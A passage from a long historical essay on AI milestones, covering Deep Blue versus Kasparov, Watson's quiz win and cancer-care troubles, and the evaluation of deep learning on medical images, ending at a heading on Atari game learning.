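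Deep Thought easily exceeded the threshold, with a performance rating of about 2660. At a tournament in California in November 1988, it tied for first place with the grandmaster Tony Miles and beat Larsen, who became the first grandmaster to lose to a computer in a regular tournament. Its results were uneven, though. *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* reports that it had tied for eighteenth at the U.S. Open in August, hampered by hardware and software faults.

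In 1989 Kasparov told a French magazine, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" The chess historian Edward Winter translated the interview in *Chess and Computers*. Later that year Kasparov beat Deep Thought in both games of a short match.

### Backgammon and checkers

A program beat a world champion at backgammon before one did at chess. In July 1979 BKG 9.8, by Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon, beat the champion, Luigi Villa, by seven points to one in Monte Carlo. A backgammon turn can begin with 21 different dice rolls, and each may allow about 20 moves, so looking far ahead is impractical. Berliner's program relied almost entirely on a good evaluation of the positions it could reach on the current turn.

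Villa's title was not at stake, and the match was short enough for the dice to matter a great deal. Berliner concluded from a later analysis that Villa had played more accurately and that the program had been lucky. Winter printed a letter from a chess enthusiast who attributed the program's success to calculating the odds of the dice better than a person could. That explanation overstated the program's accuracy and made the win sound like mere arithmetic.

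The checkers champion Marion Tinsley had lost only a few games in forty years. In 1992 he beat Chinook, a program by Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta, by four wins to two with 33 draws. They met again in Boston in August 1994 and drew the first six games. Tinsley then withdrew because he was ill, and Chinook took the title of man-machine world champion without beating him in a match. Tinsley died the following year. In 2007 Schaeffer's group proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so a program that follows their proof cannot lose.

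Fewer people noticed Chinook's title partly because of how it was won, and partly because checkers had much less prestige than chess. Schaeffer and Plaat pointed out in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997) that IBM's website for the chess match had called checkers a trivial game like tic-tac-toe. Neither BKG nor Chinook had a sponsor with IBM's interest in publicity. IBM estimated that the 1996 match between Kasparov and Deep Blue had brought it more than $250 million worth of free, favourable advertising.

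### How Deep Blue worked

Hsu and Campbell moved from Carnegie Mellon to IBM in 1989 and developed Deep Thought into Deep Blue. They designed a chip that generated moves, evaluated positions and ran an alpha-beta search, the shortened form of minimax. The designers' slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processors, describe a commercial IBM supercomputer made of 30 linked computers, with 16 of these chips in each. The supercomputer's own processors searched the first part of each line of play, then passed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched the last few half-moves.

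Together the chips examined about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, with 30 legal moves in each position, a plain minimax search 12 half-moves deep would take about 84 years. Alpha-beta with perfect move ordering would take about seven seconds. No program orders moves perfectly, and Deep Blue also followed checks, captures and other forcing lines much further, so it reached about 12 half-moves in the three minutes it usually had for a move.

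The evaluation function contained a great deal of chess knowledge. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu later wrote that the chip recognised about 8,000 patterns, each with its own value, and that they set most of these values by hand. To save time, the chip made a quick estimate first and did the full calculation only when it could affect the result. According to the slides, the designers cared less about speed than about including every evaluation term found in chess books, as well as terms for every known weakness of computers. Deep Blue therefore did not rely on brute-force search alone, and Lighthill's point that chess programs drew on human knowledge still applied.

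Most of the work between the two matches with Kasparov went into Deep Blue's chess knowledge. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked full-time on testing and improving the program from August 1996. IBM also doubled its speed, but with 30 legal moves in each position, doubling the speed of an alpha-beta search adds less than half a ply (a ply is one move by one player) to its depth. Faster hardware alone is therefore a weak explanation for the different results of 1996 and 1997. Chance and the team's preparation for Kasparov may also have played a part. Several grandmasters helped choose Deep Blue's openings.

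### The matches of 1996 and 1997

Deep Blue won the first game of the 1996 match in Philadelphia, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. Kasparov then studied Deep Blue's weaknesses, won three of the remaining games and drew two to win the match 4–2. Most experts expected him to do at least as well in the rematch in New York in May 1997. He won the first game but lost the match 3½–2½.

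The second game of the rematch troubled Kasparov most. Deep Blue could have won material with a queen move, and he expected a computer to do so. Instead it played a quiet bishop move that he thought only the best human players could find. Schaeffer and Plaat explain the choice as a result of standard chess search. As the program searched deeper, the queen move's score fell because Kasparov would have had good play in return. The program spent about 15 minutes on the position and found that the bishop move kept Deep Blue's gains without this drawback.

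Kasparov later resigned the same game in a position he could have drawn by giving check indefinitely. He could not understand how a machine capable of the bishop move could have allowed such an easy draw, and he suggested that people might have been choosing some of its moves. A human player who could find the bishop move would probably have seen the draw too. Whether Deep Blue found either depended on how many half-moves ahead it had to look. The point of the bishop move was within its search, but the draw was slightly beyond it. Schaeffer and Plaat add that the draw can't have been so easy, since Kasparov had missed it too.

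Kasparov asked to see the logs of the program's calculations, and IBM refused during the match. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, defended the refusal. He wrote that chess masters can read such a log, so giving it to Kasparov would be like bugging the hotel room where a player discusses strategy with his assistants. This is a good reason for secrecy during a match but not after it, and IBM later published the logs.

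Kasparov also complained that people changed the machine between games, which the rules allowed. *Man vs Machine*, a page on his website, describes his opponent as a supercomputer together with programmers and chess experts who reprogrammed it. Human players also get help between games, so the practice was not obviously unfair, but it meant that the match tested the team's judgement as well as the program.

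In the sixth and last game, Kasparov played a seventh move that let Deep Blue sacrifice a knight for a crushing attack, and he resigned after 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had accidentally played two familiar moves in the wrong order. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* describes Kasparov's move as a gamble that the sacrifice was not in the program's opening library. Miguel Illescas, one of IBM's grandmasters, said in a 2009 interview that the team had added it that morning, which would mean Deep Blue didn't have to work out the decisive move of the match.

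Kasparov asked for another match, but IBM declined and retired the machine. Kasparov wrote in *Deep Thinking* (2017) that after studying the games with modern programs, he respected the Deep Blue team more and thought less of both his own play and the machine's.

### One exhibition match

Deep Blue's win did not make it world champion. It had not qualified through any tournament, no title was at stake, and the match had six games, whereas Kasparov's last title defence had been scheduled for twenty. The Chess Programming Wiki describes the match as a huge advertisement for IBM rather than scientific proof that machines were superior. These are fair objections to the claim that Simon's prediction of a computer champion had come true. The Fredkin Prize, however, required only that a computer beat the champion in a regulation match, which Deep Blue did.

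The shortness of the match matters more than the missing title. Two equal players who draw half their games will each win a six-game match about 39% of the time. If one is 100 rating points weaker and they still draw half their games, the weaker player will win the match about 9% of the time. Deep Blue's one-point margin is therefore evidence that it was in Kasparov's class, but not much evidence that it was better than he was.

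Later matches removed the doubt about machines in general. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew an eight-game match with Deep Fritz, a commercial program. In 2006 Kramnik, by then the undisputed champion, lost 4–2 to a newer version. That version ran on an ordinary personal computer and examined about eight million positions a second, a small fraction of Deep Blue's speed.

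### Whether chess needed intelligence

Schaeffer and Plaat report that much of the press treated the match as a test of human dominance in intelligence. *Newsweek* called it "The Brain's Last Stand". AI researchers were less sure what it showed. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a workshop on the match's significance for the field, and the papers listed in *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997) include "Does Deep Blue use AI?" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough".

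In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. This was an unusually clear inference from ability at one task to ability at others. By 1996, Deep Thought and Deep Blue had shown that a very strong chess player could be unable to do anything else. That year, before Deep Blue won the match, Hofstadter said that he had been wrong and that chess did not require thought after all.

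The philosopher John Searle denied that Deep Blue played chess in the human sense. In a 1999 essay in the *New York Review of Books*, he imagined a man who knows nothing about chess in a locked room. People pass him symbols that mean nothing to him, he looks them up in a rule book, and he passes symbols back out. The symbols stand for chess positions and moves, so he seems to the people outside to play well. Searle argued that Deep Blue's operations were equally meaningless to the machine, and that the real contest was between Kasparov and a team of engineers.

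McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, had already answered a similar argument. Many commentators said that Deep Blue had no intelligence because it searched blindly through millions of moves. McDermott replied that any successful explanation of intelligence will have to break it down into small steps that are not intelligent, just as single neurons are not. If a grandmaster's skill came mostly from comparing the position with 10,000 others he had studied, we would call it insight, because he would be unaware of the comparisons and the right position would simply occur to him. A computer doing the same would have to check all 10,000 openly, and people would call its search blind.

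The reply works well against people who reject a machine merely because they can see its steps. It does not fully answer Searle, who asked whether the symbols meant anything to the system as a whole. But his argument applied to any program, however skilled or versatile, so the result of the match was not evidence for or against it.

McDermott also thought that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, because it was so narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece or pick one up, and it could not talk about the game it had just won. At most, he suggested, it was "a little bit" intelligent. (He admitted that after the 1996 match he had told his students it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players.)

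### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec had described this kind of imbalance in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at perceiving things and moving about. Deep Blue could find moves that grandmasters admired, but a member of IBM's team had to move the pieces.

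Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and the parts of the brain that control these activities are so efficient that we hardly notice the work. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people are not very good at it and find it hard. If he is right, how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine, which undermines one of the main reasons for choosing chess as a test of intelligence.

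The paradox is a useful warning, but it does not show that tasks easy for people are generally hard for machines. Many tasks, such as adding two small numbers, are easy for both, and some are hard for both. Nobody counts these as paradoxes, so the well-known examples are a biased sample.

### "AI as Sport"

McCarthy's remark about racing fruit flies comes from *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), a review of a book on computer chess. In it he named three methods that the pursuit of tournament wins had pushed aside:

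- Early programs discarded unpromising moves without searching them, as people do. Most programmers gave this up around 1969 because the programs sometimes discarded good moves. (McCarthy had since heard that Deep Blue did some of it deep in its search.)
- An early Soviet program noticed when a move was similar to one that had failed in a parallel position, and skipped it unless something relevant had changed. Later programs rejected the same moves millions of times.
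- People divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and analyse them somewhat separately. Chess programs treated the position as a whole.

To show what programs lost by relying on deep search, McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He thought people would play almost as well as on the usual board, but the extra moves would keep existing programs from searching deeply. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, such as one second per move with every program on the same model of computer, so that programmers could win only by having better ideas.

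McCarthy was right that champion-level play needed far less computation than Deep Blue used, as Kramnik's loss to a personal computer later confirmed. He was also right that discarding moves would be useful again, since later programs skipped many unpromising lines or searched them less deeply. His claim that dividing up positions was absolutely necessary for Go has held up less well, since AlphaGo, which beat one of the best Go players in 2016, had no separate mechanism for it.

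McCarthy blamed the sponsors as well as the programmers. In the 1970s he told an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that a student's program for finding checkmating combinations contributed to recognising complex patterns in general. The official agreed but asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's support. McCarthy suspected that large companies now found computer chess easier to justify as publicity than as research.

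### The AI effect

In *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of AI, Pamela McCorduck noticed that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics responded that it was not thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had expressed the same idea in about 1970, saying, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Hofstadter's book made the sentence famous with "AI" in place of "intelligence". In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that "every time we figure out a piece of [AI], it stops being magical" and that people then say it is just computation.

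McCorduck, Tesler and Brooks suggest that critics keep changing the standard to protect the idea that people are special. The usual reply is that the critics have learned from the machines' results. They used chess as a proxy for general intelligence because people who were good at it seemed intelligent in other ways. If a machine becomes good at chess and nothing else, chess was a bad proxy and they should drop it.

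Deep Blue had no abilities outside chess, and its chips could not be used for anything else, which supports this reply. IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page of company history, claims that the technology helped supercomputers to discover drugs, assess financial risk, search large databases and study human genes. But the claim concerns methods for making many processors work together, which engineers could apply to other problems by writing other programs. Deep Blue's chess knowledge was no use for finding a drug. The evidence therefore contradicted Hofstadter's prediction, and he had good reason to change his mind.

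McCorduck's complaint does fit the commentators whom McDermott criticised. They rejected Deep Blue because its method was visible and mechanical, a reason that would rule out every possible machine, even one with all the abilities of a person. The two reactions are easy to confuse because both lead to the conclusion that chess doesn't show intelligence. One way to tell them apart is to ask what further evidence would have changed the critic's mind.

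The dispute has continued with language models. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, published in November 2025, Deni Ellis Béchard describes a friend who thinks AI is already humanlike and argues that most people in 1995 would have agreed if they could have seen today's systems. Béchard largely agrees that the standard keeps changing, and he notes that GPT-4.5's success at the Turing test in 2025 barely made the news. But he also thinks something is missing, because humans have bodies and our understanding of intelligence has grown. The question now matters commercially too. Under an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, a panel of experts must verify any announcement by OpenAI that it has reached artificial general intelligence.

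The friend's thought experiment can be partly checked, because some people stated their standards at the time. In the 1989 interview, Kasparov asked whether anyone could imagine a machine writing a novel or poetry, or conducting the interview instead of the journalist. McDermott wanted a machine that could recognise a chess piece and discuss its own game. Current language models can conduct an interview, write poems, identify the pieces in a photograph and discuss a game at length. They meet much of the standard to which Kasparov and McDermott held chess computers, though neither man would have had to accept a few examples as proof of general intelligence.

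Chen, Belkin and colleagues relied on this kind of breadth in their 2026 *Nature* article. But Konigsberg's objection of the same year, like Searle's, would apply no matter how many tasks the models could do.

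## From a quiz show to medical images, 2011 to 2026

Ten years after Deep Blue's victory, IBM was looking for another public contest. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) explain that they wanted a challenge as popular as the chess match but closer to the company's business, which increasingly involved finding answers in large collections of documents. They chose *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz in which three contestants race to answer questions on almost any subject and lose money when they are wrong. IBM named its system Watson, after the company's founder.

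### How Watson answered questions

The team set its target by studying nearly 2,000 past games. Winners typically answered 40 to 50% of the questions and got 85 to 95% of those right. Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row, answered 62% and got 92% of those right. The team estimated that a computer would have to attempt about 70% of the questions and get more than 80% of those right, answering each in three seconds or less. IBM and the producers agreed to leave out questions with pictures or sound and those that the host had to explain.

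One practice question asked who took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594. Watson handled such a question as follows:

1. It analysed the wording to work out what type of answer was wanted, in this case a man.
2. It searched a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts, and collected several hundred candidate answers. It had no internet access.
3. A quick check reduced these to about 100.
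4. It searched again for passages that mentioned each candidate together with the words of the question. More than 50 small programs then scored the evidence. Some counted matching words, and others compared grammar, dates or places.
5. A formula combined the scores into an estimate of how likely each candidate was to be right. The team had fitted this formula to old questions with known answers. Watson pressed its buzzer only if the best estimate was high enough.

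The two leading candidates for the tax collector were Cervantes and Thoreau. The program that compared dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

In February 2011 Watson beat Jennings and another champion, Brad Rutter. Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* gives the final scores as $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. Ferrucci's team had warned that one or two games would be too few to measure how well Watson answered questions, partly because a large bet can decide a game. A technology analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM nevertheless called Watson "the most significant break-through of this century".

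### Watson in cancer care

The day after the last episode, IBM and the speech-recognition company Nuance (2011) announced that they would adapt Watson for medicine. They said doctors could use it to go through textbooks, journals and earlier cases, which might help them "confidently determine the most likely diagnosis and treatment options". They expected the first products within two years. David Ferrucci, who had led Watson's development, was more cautious. According to a *New York Times* article excerpted in Slashdot's *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*, he had to explain to his own company that Watson was built to identify word patterns and predict the answers to trivia questions.

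MD Anderson, a large cancer hospital in Houston, was one of IBM's first medical partners and used Watson to develop a system to advise its doctors. Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* summarises an audit that put the cost at more than $62 million. The project had switched from leukaemia to lung cancer, and the hospital had replaced its medical records system with one that the adviser could not use. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes the auditors' finding that no doctor was using the adviser to treat patients in September 2016. The auditors examined the project's management, not its science, and staff told them that the system's advice on lung cancer agreed with experts 90% of the time. The project's collapse is therefore weak evidence that the advice was bad.

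IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. In a 2017 investigation, republished by Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, the medical news site STAT found no published study of the product's effect on patients. A South Korean surgeon said Watson sometimes recommended a drug for patients whose breast cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, though he gave that drug only when it had. Watson supported the recommendation with a study of patients whose cancer had spread.

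A year later STAT obtained internal IBM documents in which medical experts described "unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In an example reported in Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018), Watson recommended giving a severely bleeding patient a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) adds that the advice harmed no patients and that the doctors and engineers had trained the system on hypothetical cases. IBM replied that the account was inaccurate and out of date.

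Most studies of Watson for Oncology measured only how often it agreed with doctors. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, found 26 such studies, with agreement ranging from 23% to 96%. The rate depends heavily on how agreement is defined, because Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, had full details for 1,738 patients. Doctors chose a "recommended" treatment for 55% of them, and either a "recommended" or a "for consideration" treatment for 84%.

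Watson's agreement with doctors could be low even when its advice was medically sound. South Korean researchers found that national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. Even high agreement did not show that patients benefited, since it meant that Watson's advice matched what doctors already thought. The best case for the product came from a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists and followed Watson's advice almost every time. Its patients may well have been better off, though nobody had measured this.

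### From quiz questions to treatments

Watson won the quiz by finding candidate answers in text and weighing the evidence for each. According to STAT, Watson for Oncology instead based its treatment recommendations on what the doctors in New York had taught it, and searched the medical literature only for articles to display beside each recommendation. In this respect it was closer to an expert system like MYCIN than to the Watson that won the quiz. The quiz victory was therefore evidence for a method that played little part in how the cancer product chose treatments.

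The quiz method would have been hard to apply to medicine. A quiz question contains everything a contestant needs and has one right answer, which someone has usually written down. A medical record is full of abbreviations, gaps and errors. Lynda Chin, who led the MD Anderson project, said teaching a machine to read one was much harder than anyone had expected. The right answer may also be unknown. STAT watched three specialists try to decide what Watson should recommend when bladder cancer persists after six rounds of chemotherapy, a question on which there was very little evidence.

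Watson had learned to weigh evidence by training on thousands of questions with known answers. To learn cancer care the same way, it would have needed records of thousands of similar patients, showing what treatment each received and what happened afterwards. Chin's team could not collect enough of them. Ferrucci and colleagues had already seen how much their system depended on such examples when they tried it on a different collection of factual questions. It got 51% right at first and 67% after they added components for that collection and retrained it on similar questions. If the system needed new training to move from one kind of trivia to another, the *Jeopardy!* result gave little reason to expect it to succeed in medicine without new training.

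In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics part of its health business, as Ridley (2022) reported in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*.

### Networks that read images

Several of these problems did not arise with medical images. A computer can use an X-ray or a photograph directly, the question is often just whether a disease is present, and hospitals had large collections that doctors had already interpreted.

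The programs were neural networks suited to images. Such a network receives an image as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each point. Its first layer applies many small filters across the grid, each responding to a simple pattern such as an edge. Later layers combine these patterns into larger ones, and the last layer gives a score for each disease. During training, the program compares the score with the doctor's label and adjusts the filters slightly to reduce the error. Programmers therefore don't have to describe what a diseased eye looks like, as the builders of MYCIN or INTERNIST-1 would have had to.

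In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto used a network of this kind to win the ImageNet photograph-recognition contest by a wide margin. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton compared the radiology profession to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He considered it obvious that such networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

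Three studies published within about a year of this remark seemed to support him. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Retinal Fundus Photographs*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) at Google looked for eye damage caused by diabetes. They trained a network on about 128,000 photographs of the retina, each graded by several eye doctors. The bar was the majority opinion of seven or eight ophthalmologists on two new sets of photographs, and the same ophthalmologists were the comparator. Two measures describe the result:

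- Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test flags.
- Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears.

At one setting, the network's sensitivity was 90.3% on one image set and 87.0% on the other, with a specificity of about 98% on both. At a more cautious setting, it caught about 97% of the diseased cases but flagged more healthy ones. Its performance was similar to that of the individual ophthalmologists, who had a slight advantage because their votes helped to form the majority.

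Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) at Stanford used biopsy results as a more reliable standard in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*. Their program had to tell common skin cancers from harmless growths, and melanomas from ordinary moles, in photographs of biopsied growths. They compared it with 21 dermatologists, who decided from each photograph whether to biopsy or treat the growth or to reassure the patient. The program did at least as well as the average dermatologist and better than most of them.

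*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), also from Stanford, claimed "radiologist-level" detection of pneumonia on chest X-rays. Four radiologists labelled 420 test images. There was no independent diagnosis, so the researchers scored each radiologist against the other three and the program against all four. They used the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct positives, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases. A perfect score is 1. The program scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, though the best of them scored 0.442. Andrew Ng, one of the senior researchers, asked on Twitter whether radiologists should be worried about their jobs. The scores are more striking for showing how much the four radiologists disagreed. They agreed so little on what counted as pneumonia that a small lead in F1 can't show who diagnosed the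 patients more accurately.

### Labels, missing histories and selected images

CheXNet learned from about 112,000 X-rays, which another program had labeled by searching radiologists' written reports for the names of diseases. The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner looked through many of the images and concluded that a large number of the labels were wrong. Some random errors in training labels do little harm, but systematic errors can lead a network to learn the wrong patterns.

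Even correct labels can do this. In the same collection, most patients with a collapsed lung had already received a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues trained a network to detect collapsed lungs and measured how well it ranked X-rays with the condition above those without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.94 for patients with a drain but only 0.77 for those without one, who are the patients who need a diagnosis. Members of the Stanford skin cancer group noticed a similar problem in their own program, which was more likely to call a growth malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because dermatologists tend to measure the growths that worry them.

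Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, found that a network could tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray had come from. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of one hospital's X-rays and about 1% of another's, so recognising the hospital was a good way to guess the diagnosis. A network trained on images from both hospitals had an area under the ROC curve of 0.93 on new images from the same hospitals, but 0.82 on images from a third.

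The comparisons also put the doctors at a disadvantage. Pneumonia and fluid from a failing heart can look alike on an X-ray, and a radiologist would normally use the patient's fever, cough and earlier X-rays to tell them apart. The radiologists compared with CheXNet had none of this and saw only the view from the front. A dermatologist in a clinic can feel a growth, ask whether it has changed and look at the patient's other moles. Withholding such information makes the comparison fair as a test of reading images, but it lowers the doctors' scores below what they would be in a clinic.

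The choice of images also limited what the published scores showed. Gulshan and colleagues calculated their main results from photographs clear enough to grade. The Stanford dermatology test used images of biopsied growths, but most spots that worry people are never biopsied. A program might do better or worse on the images left out.

### The effect of rare disease

Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same outside the test, the meaning of a positive result depends on how many people have the disease. Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and give it to 1,000 people:

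| | Half have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 500 | 10 |
| Correct positives | 450 | 9 |
| People without the disease | 500 | 990 |
| False positives | 50 | 99 |
| Share of positives that are right | 450 / 500 = 90% | 9 / 108 = 8% |

This follows from Bayes' rule, which de Dombal's team had applied to abdominal pain in Leeds. The test is wrong equally often for diseased and healthy people, but when the disease is rare, many more of the people tested are healthy, so most of its mistakes are false positives. Researchers often include many images of disease in a test set because they would otherwise need an enormous number of images to measure sensitivity. This is sensible, but a reader who takes "90% accurate" to mean that a positive result is 90% likely to be right would be badly mistaken about a screening programme.

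### Firmer evidence

Liu, Faes and colleagues (2019) reviewed 82 studies of diagnostic accuracy in *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases from medical imaging*. Only 25 had tested a program on data from a separate source, and only 14 of those had compared it with professionals on the same images. In these 14, average sensitivity was 87.0% for the programs and 86.4% for the professionals, and average specificity was 92.5% for the programs and 90.5% for the professionals. The review supports the claim that networks could match professionals at reading an image, but gives no good reason to think they were clearly better. It also confirmed that the missing histories were a general problem, since only four studies had given the professionals the additional clinical information they would normally have.

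The trial of IDx-DR, another program for diabetic eye disease, compared it not with doctors but with minimum results that its makers had agreed in advance with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Sensitivity had to be above 85% and specificity above 82.5%, both by a statistically significant margin. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. Staff with no experience of eye photography took pictures of 900 patients at ten primary care clinics, and a specialist reading centre determined the correct diagnoses from more detailed images. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR to tell patients whether they needed to see an eye specialist, without a doctor checking the image.

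These scores are no better than those of Gulshan and colleagues, but they are much stronger evidence. The researchers could not choose a favourable passing score afterwards, and the patients, clinics and photographers were like those in ordinary use of the program. About a quarter of the patients had the disease, so roughly three in four positive results were correct. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it did not cover other eye diseases.

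Conditions were harder for Google's program in Thailand, where nurses photographed patients' eyes and often waited weeks for a specialist to read the pictures. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed its use at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. The program could give an answer in minutes, but it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Most clinics had no room dark enough for good photographs. When the program rejected an image, the rules required a referral, and some patients would have to miss a day's work to travel to a specialist. This frustrated nurses when they could read the image themselves. Slow internet connections also kept patients waiting.

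The difficulties Beede and colleagues described came from lighting, rules and travel, which a test on stored photographs leaves out. They did not show that the program misread the pictures it accepted. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) followed more than 7,600 patients at Thai clinics. The program's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the images, and specificity was about 95% for both.

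### The Swedish breast cancer trial

Breast screening had already given doctors a reason to distrust good test scores. In 1998 the FDA approved the first program for marking suspicious areas on mammograms, and most American clinics adopted this kind of software. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) compared radiologists working with and without it and found no improvement in diagnostic accuracy.

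The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a newer program by randomly assigning more than 105,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other kind, the program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, with suspicious areas marked. In both groups, radiologists decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

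The researchers published their results in stages. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)* that screening with the program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and false alarms rose from 1.4% to 1.5% of women. About three in ten of the women called back had cancer, which is a good result for a disease this rare.

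Finding more cancers isn't always an advantage, because some would never have caused harm. The main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it. The 12% reduction could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The program still passed the trial's test, because the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the program and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

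This is the best evidence so far that an image-reading program can help patients, or at least save work without harming them, though it does not yet show that fewer women die of breast cancer. The evidence is for radiologists working with a program, so we can infer little from it about what would happen without the radiologists. Much of the saving came from dropping the second reader, and American clinics do not usually have one.

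### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's remark

The longer of Hinton's two deadlines passed in 2026, and radiologists are in short supply. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reported that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025 and that radiologists' average pay was about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated that the country was short of 29% of the specialists it needed in 2024 and expected the shortage to reach 39% by 2029.

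The tools have spread at the same time. By the middle of 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that used AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. In a 2024 survey by the European Society of Radiology, 48% of respondents used AI in their work, compared with 20% in 2018. Most products do one job, such as flagging a possible stroke so that a radiologist looks at that scan first. In one study of three Canadian hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, performing procedures, teaching and advising other doctors. Demand for scans has also grown, and faster reading may encourage doctors to order more of them.

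Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The Thai and Swedish results support him on image analysis. But his advice was to stop training radiologists, which assumed that what was true of one part of the job was true of all of it. A doctor who began specialist training in the United States in 2016 would have qualified in about 2021, at the end of Hinton's shorter deadline. If hospitals had followed his advice, they would now be missing about five years of newly qualified radiologists.

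## Games learned from play, 2013 to 2022

Deep Blue's designers had built a great deal of chess knowledge into their machine, and none of it was useful for other games. From 2013, researchers began to announce successes in which a single learning method mastered many games. These wins supported a larger claim because they were evidence about a method, which might also work on problems outside games.

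The image-reading networks had needed thousands of labelled pictures, but a game supplies its own feedback. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards such as points or wins, and adjusts itself to earn more of them. Samuel's checkers program was an early example of a similar approach. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program whose neural network learned by playing against itself. Canaan, Salge and colleagues report in *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) that the last version of TD-Gammon lost a 40-game series to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point.

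Attempts to repeat the success in backgammon with chess, Go and checkers went less well. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) recall that many researchers concluded backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to explore many different positions. Mnih and his colleagues revived the idea at DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014.

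### Learning Atari games from the screen

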